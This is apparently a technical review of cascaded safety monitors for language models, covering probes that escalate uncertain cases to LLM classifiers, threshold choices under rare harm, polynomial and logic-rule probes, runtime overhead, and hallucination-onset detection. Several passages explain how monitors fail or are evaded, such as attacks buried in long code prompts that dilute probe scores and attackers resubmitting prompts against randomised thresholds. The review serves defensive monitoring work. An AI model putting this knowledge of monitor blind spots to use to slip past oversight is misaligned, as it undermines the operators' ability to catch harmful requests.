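McKenzie and colleagues centred the band on the median score, which they used as an estimate of where the probe errs most. A centre of 0.5 would have made sense if the scores were accurate probabilities, but the probes mostly scored texts too low compared with GPT-4o's labels. They also tried escalating the texts with the highest or lowest scores, and taking the maximum of the two scores or only the second one. Escalating texts that scored near the median and averaging the two scores gave the most consistent results.

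With a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B as the second stage, the cascade matched that model's performance while running it on only 40% of texts. Adding a fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B also improved on the probe alone, even though Gemma by itself did worse than the probe, presumably because the two made different errors. But when the same model was prompted instead of fine-tuned, the cascade did far worse than the probe alone. No cascade beat Llama-3.3-70B running on every text.

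These results may overstate how well the method works, because the test collections lack the texts that GPT-4o found ambiguous. In live traffic, such texts would probably make up much of the middle band, and a second model might classify them little better than the probe does.

### Why the median fails when harm is rare

Balancing the test sets matters even more. Suppose a probe's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless exchanges and 2 for harmful ones. Its AUROC would be 0.92, about the same as that of McKenzie and colleagues' probe.

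If half the exchanges are harmful, the median score is 1, and an exchange with that score is equally likely to be harmful or harmless. A threshold of 1 misclassifies 16% of the harmful exchanges and 16% of the harmless ones. The middle 20% of exchanges, with scores from about 0.59 to 1.41, include half of the misclassified ones, so the second monitor checks half of the probe's errors by running on only those exchanges.

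If only ten of a million exchanges are harmful, the median score falls to 0, the centre of the harmless curve, and the middle 20% of scores run from about −0.25 to 0.25. That range contains about 200,000 harmless exchanges but only 2.8% of the harmful ones, or 0.3 of the ten on average. A random sample of 200,000 exchanges would include two harmful ones on average, and the 200,000 with the highest scores would include nearly nine.

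The second monitor cannot correct the probe's false alarms either. A threshold with a 1% false positive rate lies at a score of 2.33, far above the middle band. At that threshold, the probe flags about 10,000 harmless exchanges and fewer than four of the ten harmful ones, and the language model checks none of the exchanges it flags.

McKenzie and colleagues do not recommend routing around the median in a deployed system, although for a different reason. They expect a real system to use the high-stakes label only to select conversations for further analysis, so high-scoring conversations would be the most worth passing on. Ranking also requires a batch, but live traffic arrives one exchange at a time, so they suggest that an operator could estimate the median from recent scores.

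### Two thresholds for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the score itself, so their cascade can process each prompt as it arrives. Prompts that score between the two thresholds go to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classifies them according to written instructions.

The simplest version is a symmetric band. The designer picks the threshold t at which the probe works best alone and escalates every request that scores between t − δ and t + δ. Increasing δ escalates more requests, from none at δ = 0 to all of them when δ is large enough. Errors below t are missed attacks, and errors above t are false alarms. Because the two differ in number and seriousness, choosing the band's lower and upper limits separately can give a lower error for the same number of calls to Flash.

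To compare such choices, Kramár and colleagues took a weighted average of the error rates. They gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks 2. They reasoned that attacks are very rare and that a system should almost never flag ordinary prompts, but that an occasional false alarm on a question about a famous security breach is acceptable.

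These weights apply to rates, so how much a single error counts depends on how common attacks are. With a million ordinary exchanges and ten attacks, flagging every ordinary exchange would add 50 to the weighted sum, and missing all ten attacks would add 5. One missed attack therefore counts as much as 10,000 false alarms, even though the weight on the false-alarm rate is ten times as large.

The results depend on the weight given to missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues first set it to 1, then raised it to 5 because the classifiers missed too many. With the higher weight, the probe they selected for the cascade missed 9% of short attacks instead of 17%, but flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts instead of 0.21%. The weight also changed which language model had the lower error. With a weight of 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.94% against 1.32%). Flash did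 better when the weight was 5 (2.04% against 2.21%), because Pro misses more attacks.

### Searching for the best pair of thresholds

Each pair of thresholds gives one escalation rate and one error on a set of prompts. A finite set yields only a finite number of these combinations, so the highest escalation rate an operator can allow may fall between two of them. Suppose one pair escalates 2% of prompts with an error of 2.6%, and another escalates 10% with an error of 2.0%. An operator who can escalate 6% could pick one of the two pairs at random for each prompt, with equal probability. On average, the cascade would then escalate 6% of prompts with an error of 2.3%.

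An operator who chooses randomly between two pairs of thresholds can reach any point on the straight line between them on a graph of error against cost, by adjusting the probability of choosing each pair. The best results available through randomising therefore lie on the lower convex hull, the line a string would form if pulled tight beneath all the points. Any pair of thresholds above that line is worse than a mixture of two others.

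Trying every pair would be slow, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of prompts. Kramár and colleagues instead start from a policy that escalates everything and remove prompts from the two ends of the ranking. The cascade clears the lowest-scoring prompts and flags the highest-scoring ones without calling Flash. Each removal saves one call and changes the error by the difference between the probe's loss and Flash's loss on that prompt. The error sometimes falls, because the probe is right where Flash is wrong.

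The two ends do not affect each other, so the algorithm can compute a separate curve of added error against calls saved for each end and take the lower hull of each curve. It then merges the segments of the two hulls in order of slope, so that each step adds the least error per call saved. Sorting the prompts takes most of the computing time, so the search takes time proportional to N log N for N prompts.

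Randomising only helps an operator meet a particular budget. The lowest error always occurs at a corner of the hull, which corresponds to one fixed pair of thresholds. Kramár and colleagues used such a pair for their main result. They also point out that randomising could help attackers, who could resubmit a prompt until the randomly chosen thresholds let it through.

### What the cascade saves

Flash alone had a weighted error of 2.04%, and the selected probe alone had 2.64%. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade of the two had a lower error than Flash alone while escalating about 8% of prompts, at roughly one fiftieth of Flash's cost. Running Flash on a random 8% would have reduced the error only to about 2.59%, so nearly all of the improvement comes from choosing which prompts to escalate.

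The cost figure does not follow directly from the escalation rate. If escalated prompts were of average length, running Flash on 8% of all prompts would cost about one twelfth as much as running it on every prompt. For the cost to fall to a fiftieth, the escalated prompts would have to be about a quarter of the average length. This is possible in a test that mixes short questions with prompts of nearly a million tokens. However, an appendix to the paper gives an escalation rate of about 3% for the same thresholds, which would reduce the cost about 33-fold at average length. The saving is large on any of these figures, but its exact size is unclear.

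The cascade's advantage in accuracy is less certain. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. Another 100 attempts could have produced a noticeably better or worse probe, and most of that uncertainty carries over to the cascade. The 95% confidence intervals of most operating points overlap. The researchers also drew the curves by varying the thresholds and plotting the results on test data, which tends to make the lowest point look slightly too good. The evidence supports the claim that the cascade performs about as well as Flash with much less computation, but doesn't establish that it performs better.

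Sending more prompts to a language model reduced the error only up to a point. Beyond that, the error rose because the model began to replace correct verdicts from the probe with wrong ones. Cascades with Flash, the smaller model, did better than those with Pro at every cost, even though Kramár and colleagues counted the text that Pro generates while reasoning as free. This ranking reverses under the other set of weights, so it might not hold for an operator who cares less about missed attacks.

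### Attacks buried in long prompts

The cascade's performance depends on how its probe is designed. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on prompts of fewer than 10,000 tokens, because training on long ones took 22 times as much computation. Their attention probe missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of those placed among code repositories.

The cause is the same dilution that makes a plain mean fail. An attention probe gives suspicious tokens more weight than others, but it still averages over the whole prompt. Suppose each of 20 harmful tokens gets 1,000 times the weight of a harmless one. In a prompt of 2,000 tokens, the harmful tokens make up 91% of the weight. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, they make up only 2%, so the average is close to that of ordinary code.

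Probes that take a maximum avoid this problem, since extra harmless text cannot lower the highest score. Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe has several sets of weights, called heads, and adds up the highest token score under each head. The rolling-window probe, which they selected for the cascade, takes an attention-weighted average within every stretch of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average. Harmful tokens then share the weight with at most nine neighbours instead of a million other tokens.

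| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 29.34% | 2.38% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.76% | 30.50% | 5.35% |
| Rolling-window probe | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.41% | 0.2% | 27.41% | 3.71% |
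| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.06% | 0.7% | 13.51% | 2.04% |

MultiMax catches almost all long attacks but flags nearly 8% of harmless long prompts. A version with 20 heads flagged 82% of those harmless prompts. The rolling window performs better because a single odd token has less influence on an average over ten tokens. It comes close to the attention probe trained on long prompts, without the extra training. The difference between them on harmless long prompts is too small to support a conclusion, since a rate of 1.23% is only about ten of the 812 prompts in that test.

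Kramár and colleagues also searched for probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the best ones. Starting from an attention probe, the system tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at a similar one that also takes maxima over tokens. This probe missed 4.76% of long attacks. The result is weaker evidence about performance on unfamiliar lengths, because the search used some long prompts to choose the best designs.

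Large language models can also miss attacks in long prompts; Flash Lite, the smallest Gemini model in the comparison, missed over half of them. Every probe in the table missed more than a quarter of multi-turn attacks, in which a harmless conversation gradually becomes malicious. The training data contained only 41 such attacks.

The weighted error hides some of these failures. The attention probe scores better than Flash Lite and MultiMax on that measure, even though an attacker could evade it nearly nine times out of ten by pasting in enough code. An operator would need to check the error on each kind of traffic separately before choosing a first stage.

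### When the probe is confidently wrong

Uncertainty routing makes this sort of failure worse. An attack diluted by a long prompt can score as low as harmless code, rather than in the uncertain middle range that goes to Flash. The cascade then clears it without running Flash, which catches 94% of long attacks. To send such attacks to Flash, the operator would have to lower the first threshold to where most harmless traffic scores, which would eliminate most of the saving.

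The same thing happens on short texts. In *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) tested median routing on four of McKenzie and colleagues' collections, where the second monitor could check about 26 texts in a batch of 128. In one conversation, a user asked how best to damage someone's car. The probe scored it near 0, although the second monitor would have scored it near 1. The conversation ranked 100th of 128 in uncertainty, so the cascade did not escalate it.

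Another text in the experiment was a routine scan report on an injured wrist. The probe correctly gave it a low score, 0.051, but this was close enough to the median for the text to rank 24th in uncertainty. The cascade therefore escalated it to the second monitor, which wrongly scored it near 1. Uncertainty routing thus failed both by missing an error that the second monitor could have corrected and by escalating a correct answer that the second monitor made worse.

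### When another check is worth its cost

Both failures occur because the rule considers only the probe. A general condition that includes both classifiers comes from Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*. They proved that a two-stage cascade minimises its combined error and cost if it escalates an input x exactly when

P(second stage correct | x) − P(first stage correct | x) > c

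Here c is the largest increase in error probability that the operator would accept to avoid running the second stage. The cascade should escalate when the second stage is expected to reduce the error probability by more than c.

Suppose c is 0.07. On one text, the probe has a 60% chance of being right and the language model has a 65% chance. On another, the probe has a 90% chance and the language model has a 99% chance. Uncertainty routing would escalate the first text, because the probe is less reliable there. But only the second text meets the condition, because its gain of 9 percentage points is greater than c, while the first text's gain is only 5 points.

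The two rules select the same inputs if the second stage is equally reliable on every input, since the gain is then largest where the probe is weakest, but they differ if the second stage is a specialist. Jitkrittum and colleagues showed this with a small general image classifier followed by a larger one trained mainly on dogs. Routing by the first model's confidence sent difficult pictures of other things to the dog specialist, which was worse at them than the small model. Flash Lite would cause a similar problem as a second stage because it misses most long attacks, so escalating them would often achieve nothing.

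They identify two other situations in which routing by confidence does badly. When labels are unreliable, the first model is unsure about inputs on which the second is no better than chance. When live data differ from the training data, the first model's confidence may no longer indicate its accuracy, as with probes trained on short prompts and used on long ones.

The condition depends on probabilities that are unknown before the second stage runs, and running it just to find them would defeat the purpose of the cascade. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore trained a small network on the first model's output to predict when the first model would be wrong and the second right. The network outperformed the first model's confidence in all three situations, but it could overfit its training examples and generalise poorly.

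Pona and colleagues applied the same idea to activation monitoring. They trained a second probe on the guarded model's activations to predict how much higher the second monitor's probability for the correct label would be than the first probe's. The cascade escalates a text when this prediction exceeds a threshold. For example, it escalated the conversation about the car but not the wrist report.

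With Gemma-3-27B as the second monitor and a budget that allowed escalating 35% of texts, this method raised AUROC by 4.0 percentage points and accuracy by 2.8 points over median routing. With a second monitor that was worse than the probe overall, the gains were 4.4 points in AUROC and 6.6 in accuracy. In that case the method escalated only about 35% of texts even when the budget allowed 80%, whereas median routing always used its whole budget.

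Median routing also averaged the scores, whereas the new method replaced the probe's score. The new method kept its advantage at low and moderate budgets when both used the same rule, so better selection explains at least part of it. For the stronger monitor, the predicted gain had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with the true gain, where 1 would be a perfect ordering.

A threshold chosen from a small sample can also miss its accuracy target on new data. Pona and colleagues required at least 80% accuracy and compared two ways of choosing a threshold over 500 random divisions of the data. When they picked a threshold that had reached 80% on the calibration set, accuracy on new data fell below 80% in 44% of trials. Using a statistical test that allowed a 10% chance of failure reduced this to 5.6%. But the cascade then escalated 45% of texts on average instead of 21%, and no threshold passed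 the test in a third of the trials. The guarantee holds for data like the calibration set, which was half high-stakes, so it does not apply to traffic in which such texts are rare.

### Thresholds for rare harm

In its simple form, the condition counts every error equally, but for a monitor, a missed attack usually does far more harm than a false alarm. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) analysed this case for systems that check a language model's reasoning. They assumed that the expensive check is always right and that the cheap one is calibrated, meaning that answers it scores 0.7 are correct 70% of the time. Under these assumptions, they proved that a rule with two thresholds is optimal.

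Applied to monitoring, their argument compares three costs. Let p be the probability that an exchange is harmful given its probe score, M the cost of missing an attack, F the cost of a false alarm and c the cost of the second check. Then:

cost of clearing = p × M
cost of flagging = (1 − p) × F
cost of escalating = c

The cascade should choose the action with the lowest expected loss. Let p be the probability that an exchange is high-stakes, and let c, M and F be the losses from an escalation, a miss and a false alarm. If c is small enough, the cascade should clear the exchange when p is below c/M, flag it when p is above 1 − c/F, and escalate it in between. The range for escalation is centered on 50% only if M and F are equal.

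Suppose that a check carries a loss of 1, a false alarm 20 and a missed attack 100,000. The cascade should then escalate every exchange with a probability of harm between 0.001% and 95%. If ten exchanges in a million are harmful, the average probability is 0.001%, so the cascade should escalate any exchange whose score makes it more suspicious than average. For the probe with the two bell curves, it would escalate every exchange scoring above 1, which is about 16% of harmless exchanges and 84% of harmful ones.

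At the other end, the probability of harm reaches 95% only when a score exceeds 8. Scores that high practically never occur, even for harmful exchanges, whose scores centre on 2. The upper threshold therefore has no effect, and the best rule is a single-threshold filter like Anthropic's. Two thresholds are useful where harm is fairly common, as in balanced test sets, or where the probe separates harmful from harmless exchanges much more sharply.

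None of this protects against a probe that is confidently wrong, because its scores then give the wrong value of p. Kiyani and colleagues remove the need for calibration with an algorithm that adjusts both thresholds as results arrive. It sends a small random share of the confidently accepted and rejected cases to the stronger check to detect errors outside the middle band. They proved that the algorithm keeps both error rates near their targets over time, however inaccurate the weaker check is.

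Random checks are slow to reveal a probe's misses when harm is rare. Suppose a probe clears five of the ten attacks in every million exchanges, and the operator checks 1% of cleared exchanges at random. On average, these checks would find one missed attack in every 20 million exchanges and require nearly 200,000 runs of the second monitor. A test set with planted attacks, such as Kramár and colleagues' long prompts, can expose the same weakness with a few hundred examples, but only for the kinds of attack its designers thought to include.

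## Costlier readings of the same activations: polynomial and rule-based probes

Anthropic's and Google's cascades end in a second language model, which takes up memory and must process the text again. A later stage could instead apply a more complex classifier to the same activations, because a linear probe uses only part of the information in them. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes such a cascade, built from a single formula that a monitor can evaluate one part at a time.

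### Multiplying activations together

A linear probe weighs each number in an activation separately, so it cannot account for cases where one number changes the meaning of another. Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first, z₁, is 1 if the user wants to disable something and −1 if the user wants to set it off. The second, z₂, is 1 if the thing is a smoke alarm and −1 if it is a bomb. Disabling an alarm (1, 1) and setting off a bomb (−1, −1) are harmful, while testing an alarm (−1, 1) and defusing a bomb (1, −1) are not. If all four requests are equally common, neither number alone is evidence of harm. The best linear probe gives both a weight of zero and scores every request 0.5.

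The product z₁z₂ separates the requests, because it is 1 for both harmful ones and −1 for both harmless ones. Adding a term of 3z₁z₂ gives the harmful requests a logit of 3 (a score of 0.95) and the harmless ones a logit of −3 (a score of 0.05).

Oldfield and colleagues' truncated polynomial classifier extends this to real activations:

logit = b + Σ wᵢzᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + Σ wᵢⱼₖzᵢzⱼzₖ + …

Here z is the activation at one layer, averaged over all the prompt's tokens. The first two terms are an ordinary linear probe, the third covers every pair of entries of z, and the fourth covers every group of three. The polynomial is called "truncated" because the monitor can stop after any degree.

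A separate weight for every product would be impractical. In Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model whose activations have 5,376 numbers, the pairs would need 29 million weights and the triples 155 billion, nearly six times as many as the model itself has. Oldfield and colleagues therefore use a low-rank form for each degree k above 1:

term of degree k = Σ λᵣ(uᵣ·z)ᵏ, for r from 1 to 64

Each uᵣ is a list of weights, like a linear probe's. For each list, the formula takes the weighted sum of the activations, raises it to the power k and multiplies it by a constant λᵣ. It then adds up the 64 results. Two lists are enough in the example, because 3z₁z₂ equals 0.75(z₁ + z₂)² − 0.75(z₁ − z₂)². For Gemma-3-27B, each degree from two to five needs 344,128 weights, and the whole polynomial has 1.38 million.

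Oldfield and colleagues also train the polynomial one degree at a time. They first train the linear probe and freeze its weights, then train the second-degree weights so that the sum of the terms fits the labels better, freeze those, and continue. The polynomial can therefore be cut off at a lower degree and still work as a classifier. When they trained all the terms together, the full polynomial worked but the shortened versions were unreliable.

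In the cascade, the monitor computes the linear score first and stops if that score is below a threshold τ or above 1 − τ. Otherwise it adds the next term and checks again. With τ = 0.1, a request to disable an alarm scores 0.5 after the linear term, so the monitor continues. The second term raises the score to 0.95, and the monitor stops without computing the third, fourth and fifth terms.

This is uncertainty routing again, so the later terms cannot correct the linear term when its score is confident but wrong. All the terms also use the same averaged activations, so if averaging has diluted a short attack in a long prompt, the later terms are computed from that diluted average too.

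### What the extra terms add

Oldfield and colleagues tested the polynomial probe on WildGuardMix, a public collection of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them written to deceive safeguards. They trained on up to 86,800 prompts and tested on 1,700. They scored the probes by F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful). They compared the polynomial probe with a linear probe, a bilinear probe (which uses only products of pairs of activations), and a multilayer probe (a small neural network with as many weights as the polynomial probe).

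| Guarded model | Linear | Bilinear | Multilayer | Polynomial, degree 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial gained between 0.04 and 1.35 points over the linear probe and less than a point over the multilayer probe. Some of these gaps represent only a few test prompts. The gains were larger for certain kinds of harm, reaching almost 10 points of accuracy over the linear probe on requests for private information about individuals. But every probe scored 95 to 98 on held-back training data and about ten points lower on the test set, so the drop on unfamiliar prompts was far larger than the overall gain from changing the probe. Higher degrees did not always help, and the benefit levelled off when the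 researchers continued to degree ten.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) also finds that the value of a non-linear probe depends on the task. When gpt-oss-20b reasoned at length, small neural networks were better than linear probes at predicting whether it would solve a problem (an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.64), but they were little or no better under standard settings.

On Gemma-3-27B, the cascade often matched the full polynomial while evaluating only slightly more weights per prompt, on average, than the linear probe. It must therefore have stopped at the first term for nearly all prompts. The full polynomial has 257 times as many weights as the linear probe, so evaluating every term for even 1% of prompts would raise the average to about 3.6 times the linear probe's weight count.

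However, stopping early saves very little computation in absolute terms. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the full polynomial needs about 1.4 million multiplications, fewer than the 5.4 million additions needed to average the activations. Gemma itself needs about 27 trillion multiplications for the same prompt. An operator with one such monitor could evaluate every term on every prompt and avoid the risk of stopping too soon. Stopping early would matter more if a thousand polynomials scored every token, because evaluating them all in full would add about 5% to the model's arithmetic.

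Oldfield and colleagues also compared the probes with separate language models. On Gemma-3-27B activations from a single layer, the polynomial probe reached an F1 of 88.5 and the linear probe 86.9. GPT-4o mini scored 86.6, Claude 3 Haiku 83.2, and Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, 76.9. The probes were trained on WildGuardMix and the language models were not, and the researchers did little to refine the language models' instructions. Since even the linear probe outscored all three language models, the probes' advantage is probably due more to matching training data than to the polynomial terms.

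The probes' advantage shrank on data labelled under different rules. In ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot prompts, about 7% of prompts are labelled toxic. Only 44% of the prompts flagged by the polynomial probe had that label, compared with 33% for the linear probe. Some of these errors reflect different standards for what counts as harmful. For example, the polynomial probe flagged a request for a love story in which the girl dies, which ToxicChat counts as harmless.

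### Reading more tokens and layers

A probe that uses more compute can also draw on more of the activations. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) built probes that first summarise the tokens within each layer and then combine the layer summaries. They compared three ways of doing both steps. Direct pooling takes an average or maximum. Scoring attention learns how much weight to give each token and layer. Multi-head attention, the most elaborate, also compares the tokens with one another before summarising them.

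| Probe on Llama-3.2-3B | Added weights | F1, WildGuardMix | F1, ToxicChat | F1, ToxicChat after training on WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct pooling | 3,000 | 82.8 | 73.5 | 53.3 |
| Scoring attention | 100,000 | 86.0 | 80.5 | 64.8 |
| Multi-head attention | 35 million | 88.6 | 84.5 | 72.9 |

On WildGuardMix, scoring attention reached 86.0, against 84.5 for Oldfield and colleagues' polynomial on a closely related version of the same model, and used about an eighth as many weights. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that choosing which tokens and layers to read helps more than multiplying together the numbers in one averaged activation. The most elaborate probe nearly matched WildGuard, a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier that scored 88.9.

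The useful information was spread across more than one layer. The scoring probe distributed its weight over layers 17 to 28 for prompts it correctly classed as toxic, but relied mostly on the last two layers for harmless ones. A designer who picks one layer in advance may therefore miss useful information.

### Rules that people can read

None of these probes explains its decisions well. A polynomial shows the exact contribution of each pair of numbers, but this helps little when thousands of pairs contribute. For a prompt asking how to make a nuclear bomb, the most influential pairs that Oldfield and colleagues found each added only 0.005 to a logit of 18.11.

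*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that products of a few probe scores worked better than products of raw activations in a test that depended on how the grammatical numbers of a subject and a verb combine. A monitor could likewise detect a few recognisable concepts first and then combine them. The monitor in *GAVEL* (2026) does this by applying logical rules to elements detected in a model's activations.

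In *GATEWATCH*, Spanioli and David (2026) instead learn the rules from labelled examples. Their system takes its concepts from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite an activation as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any token. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as promotional offers, but others have no clear meaning.

GateWatch turns each feature into three yes-or-no values: whether it is active at the last token, at any token, and at two or more tokens. It keeps the values whose frequency differs most between positive and negative examples, then looks for a short rule that combines them with AND, OR, NOT and "exactly one of". One method for finding the rule fits a linear classifier, rounds its weights to whole numbers, uses chip-design software to convert the arithmetic into logic gates, and then removes gates that add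 little accuracy. A second method searches for short formulas directly, and a third trains a network whose nodes become logic gates during training.

One finished rule sorts workplace support tickets into personnel and IT matters with a single OR gate, which flags a ticket as a personnel matter if either of two features is active at the last token. A rule of this kind could also handle the alarm and bomb example. However, GateWatch would probably discard the features that rule would need, because it ranks each feature separately and neither is evidence of harm without the other.

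Readable rules can still be hard to understand. One rule for deciding whether a sentence answers a question relied on features described as crisis terminology, intellectual property and punctuation. The descriptions are machine-generated and sometimes wrong. Spanioli and David have not tested whether people understand the rules better than they understand a list of a linear probe's largest weights.

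On 24 classification tasks with Gemma-2-9B, GateWatch's readable rules averaged 80.5% accuracy. Each rule had at most five gates and was found by direct search. The best activation probe reached 83.8%, and a linear classifier that could use all 16,000 features of one autoencoder reached 81.7%.

The comparison gives GateWatch an advantage, because it could use all 42 layers and every token, while the other probes saw only the last token at layer 20. With the same restriction, GateWatch's accuracy fell to 74.0%. Using logical rules lowered accuracy very little. Other classifiers given the same few features did no better than the search-built rules, so most of the loss probably comes from using so few features. On 13 tasks where the presence of certain concepts decides the answer, such as recognising five-star reviews, GateWatch beat the autoencoder classifier by 2.6 points on average. It trailed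 by 5.6 points on the other 11, where the answer depends on how statements or concepts relate. None of the tests used live traffic or involved monitoring an agent for unsafe behaviour.

### Moving and storing activations

Counting multiplications understates the time and memory an elaborate probe needs. The engine that runs a language model must also copy the activations, keep them until the probe needs them and coordinate this with its other work. Meyoyan and Del Corro's largest probe has about 1% as many weights as the guarded model, but it raised the time per prompt from 26 to 40 milliseconds. Even direct pooling, which requires almost no arithmetic, added 3 milliseconds. The model generated only one token per prompt in these tests, so the relative delay would be smaller in ordinary use. Running Llama Guard 3 before the model took 123 milliseconds in total and raised peak memory from 6.5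 to 22.8 gigabytes.

The time and storage a probe needs depend heavily on how much it reads. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) measured less than 0.7 milliseconds for a linear probe that read only the last prompt token, even across every layer of Llama-3.3-70B. The experiments in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) instead saved activations throughout generation, which slowed the models substantially and accounted for most of the roughly 3 terabytes of stored data.

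Standard inference engines are not built to expose activations. For example, vLLM, a popular open-source engine, does not expose them by default, as Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) note in *vLLM Hook v1*. Their plug-in adds access with a small slowdown, but they advise developers to read as few internal states as possible.

An early exit written as an ordinary "if" statement could fail because engines save time by recording a sequence of graphics-processor operations once and then replaying it. *Runtime Observability for Heterogeneous Attention Memory* (2026) describes a similar failure in a tool that measures a model's attention memory. The tool's simplest form cut throughput by 52.8%, so the developers tried to run it on only one call in 64. Because the code that chose the calls ran only during recording, the recording left the measurement out altogether.

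Spanioli and David measured this overhead by running 1,000 probes of each kind alongside Gemma-2-9B. They recorded throughput and the memory left for the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for text the engine has already processed. With a smaller cache, the engine can handle only fewer or shorter conversations at once.

| 1,000 probes | Weights (MiB) | Stored per request (KiB) | Throughput kept | Cache space kept |
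|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one layer, last token | 6.8 | None | 98.5% | 99.9% |
| Linear, all layers and tokens, buffered | 287 | 588 | 85.1% | 76.5% |
| Linear, all layers and tokens, streamed | 287 | 3.9 | 95.8% | 99.3% |
| Multilayer, all layers and tokens | 4,594 | 588 | 81.3% | 68.5% |
| Autoencoder with selected features, all layers and tokens | 1,541 | 439 | 66.1% | 72.2% |
| GateWatch, all layers and tokens | 27 | 0.98 | 97.1% | 99.8% |

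The two linear versions that read all layers and tokens compute the same scores. The buffered version stores an average activation for every layer and applies the probes at the end. The streamed version applies the weights as each layer runs and keeps only a running score for each probe. This works because averaging the scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation. Streaming alone recovered most of the lost throughput and nearly all the lost cache space.

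GateWatch stores even less. It computes only the features that its rules use, shares them between rules and keeps a few bits for each. A five-gate rule has at most six inputs, so the engine can look up its answer in a 64-entry table. Under a steady load of eight requests per second, GateWatch raised the slowest 1% of token times by 5.5%, while the multilayer probes raised them by 23.7%. Most of the 1,000 rules were synthetic, and many of the competing probes had random weights, so these tests measure overhead and not accuracy.

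In the first row of the table, linear probes on the last token of one layer slowed the model slightly less than GateWatch did and were more accurate on the 24 tasks, at 83.8%. GateWatch is the better choice if an operator needs readable rules, or needs many monitors that can react to something in the middle of a long text.

### When to read again and when to call a language model

Counting only arithmetic, a second reading of the activations almost always saves more computation than it uses. Even if Oldfield and colleagues' full polynomial ran on every token, it would break even by sparing an 8-billion-parameter monitor one prompt in about 5,800. But handling the activations can also slow the guarded model. Slowing a 27-billion-parameter model by 1% is equivalent to the computation of running the 8-billion-parameter monitor on about 3.4% of traffic. A polynomial that uses a layer the first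 probe already reads should avoid most of this slowdown, while a probe that needs every layer and token may not.

A language model's advantage over a probe is accuracy, especially in avoiding false alarms. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, compared probes and text monitors on replies from Qwen2.5-32B. With thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate on calibration data, their rolling probe and a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter language model both caught 92.8% of harmful replies, but the probe flagged 6.8% of harmless replies, compared with 0.2% for the language model.

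The ranking reversed when the monitors scored replies as they were being written. The rolling probe caught 91.3% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless ones, while the fine-tuned language model caught 57.5% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 16.3% of harmless ones. Qwen3Guard, a text monitor designed for streaming, caught 94.8% and usually raised the alarm earlier, but it flagged 5.8% of harmless replies and needed about 760,000 times as much computation as the probe.

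The probe loses most of that saving if an operator has to run the text through another model to get activations. A language model is also easier to adapt to a new kind of harm, because an operator can change its written instructions, whereas a probe needs new labelled examples. Meyoyan and Del Corro conclude that a separate guard model may still be necessary where threats change quickly. Oldfield and colleagues suggest adding a language model as the final stage, after the polynomial probe.

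## Detecting the start of a hallucination: delay against false alarms

Guan, Chen and Pan's test on unfinished replies showed how many harmful replies each monitor caught. An operator who wants to interrupt a reply also needs to know how much bad text reaches the user before the alarm. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) measured this delay for hallucinations, which are passages where a language model makes false or unsupported claims.

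Itkin treated the task as quickest change detection, a branch of statistics about noticing as soon as possible that a stream of measurements has begun to behave differently. It is also used to detect machine faults, network intrusions and the start of epidemics. The field's main theorem gives the shortest possible delay at a given rate of false alarms. Itkin's fastest detector missed most hallucinations and took about nine times this minimum delay to detect the ones it caught.

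### Onset, run length and delay

The onset of a hallucination is the position of the first hallucinated token in a reply. If the first 40 tokens are accurate and the 41st begins an invented date, the onset is 41. The monitor scores each token as it arrives, using only that token and earlier ones, and raises an alarm at some position.

Two numbers describe a detector's performance. The average run length is the mean number of accurate tokens between false alarms, so a run length of 100 corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 1% per token. The expected detection delay is the mean number of tokens from the start of a hallucination to the alarm.

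Lowering the threshold shortens both the detection delay and the time until a false alarm. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with random numbers whose mean rises from 0 to 0.1 after the 500th, while their standard deviation stays at 1. The change is too small to see on a graph. With a threshold of 2, a detector raised the alarm 60 observations after the change. With a threshold of 1, it would have reacted faster but already raised a false alarm at observation 112.

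Itkin used a run length of 100 tokens for the main results. The replies in the test data average about 126 tokens, so a monitor with this run length raises roughly one false alarm per accurate reply. Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky (2022) prove a formula for the required run length in *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration*. By this formula, a monitor needs an average run length of at least 11,881 tokens to keep the chance of a false alarm within any 120 tokens to 1%.

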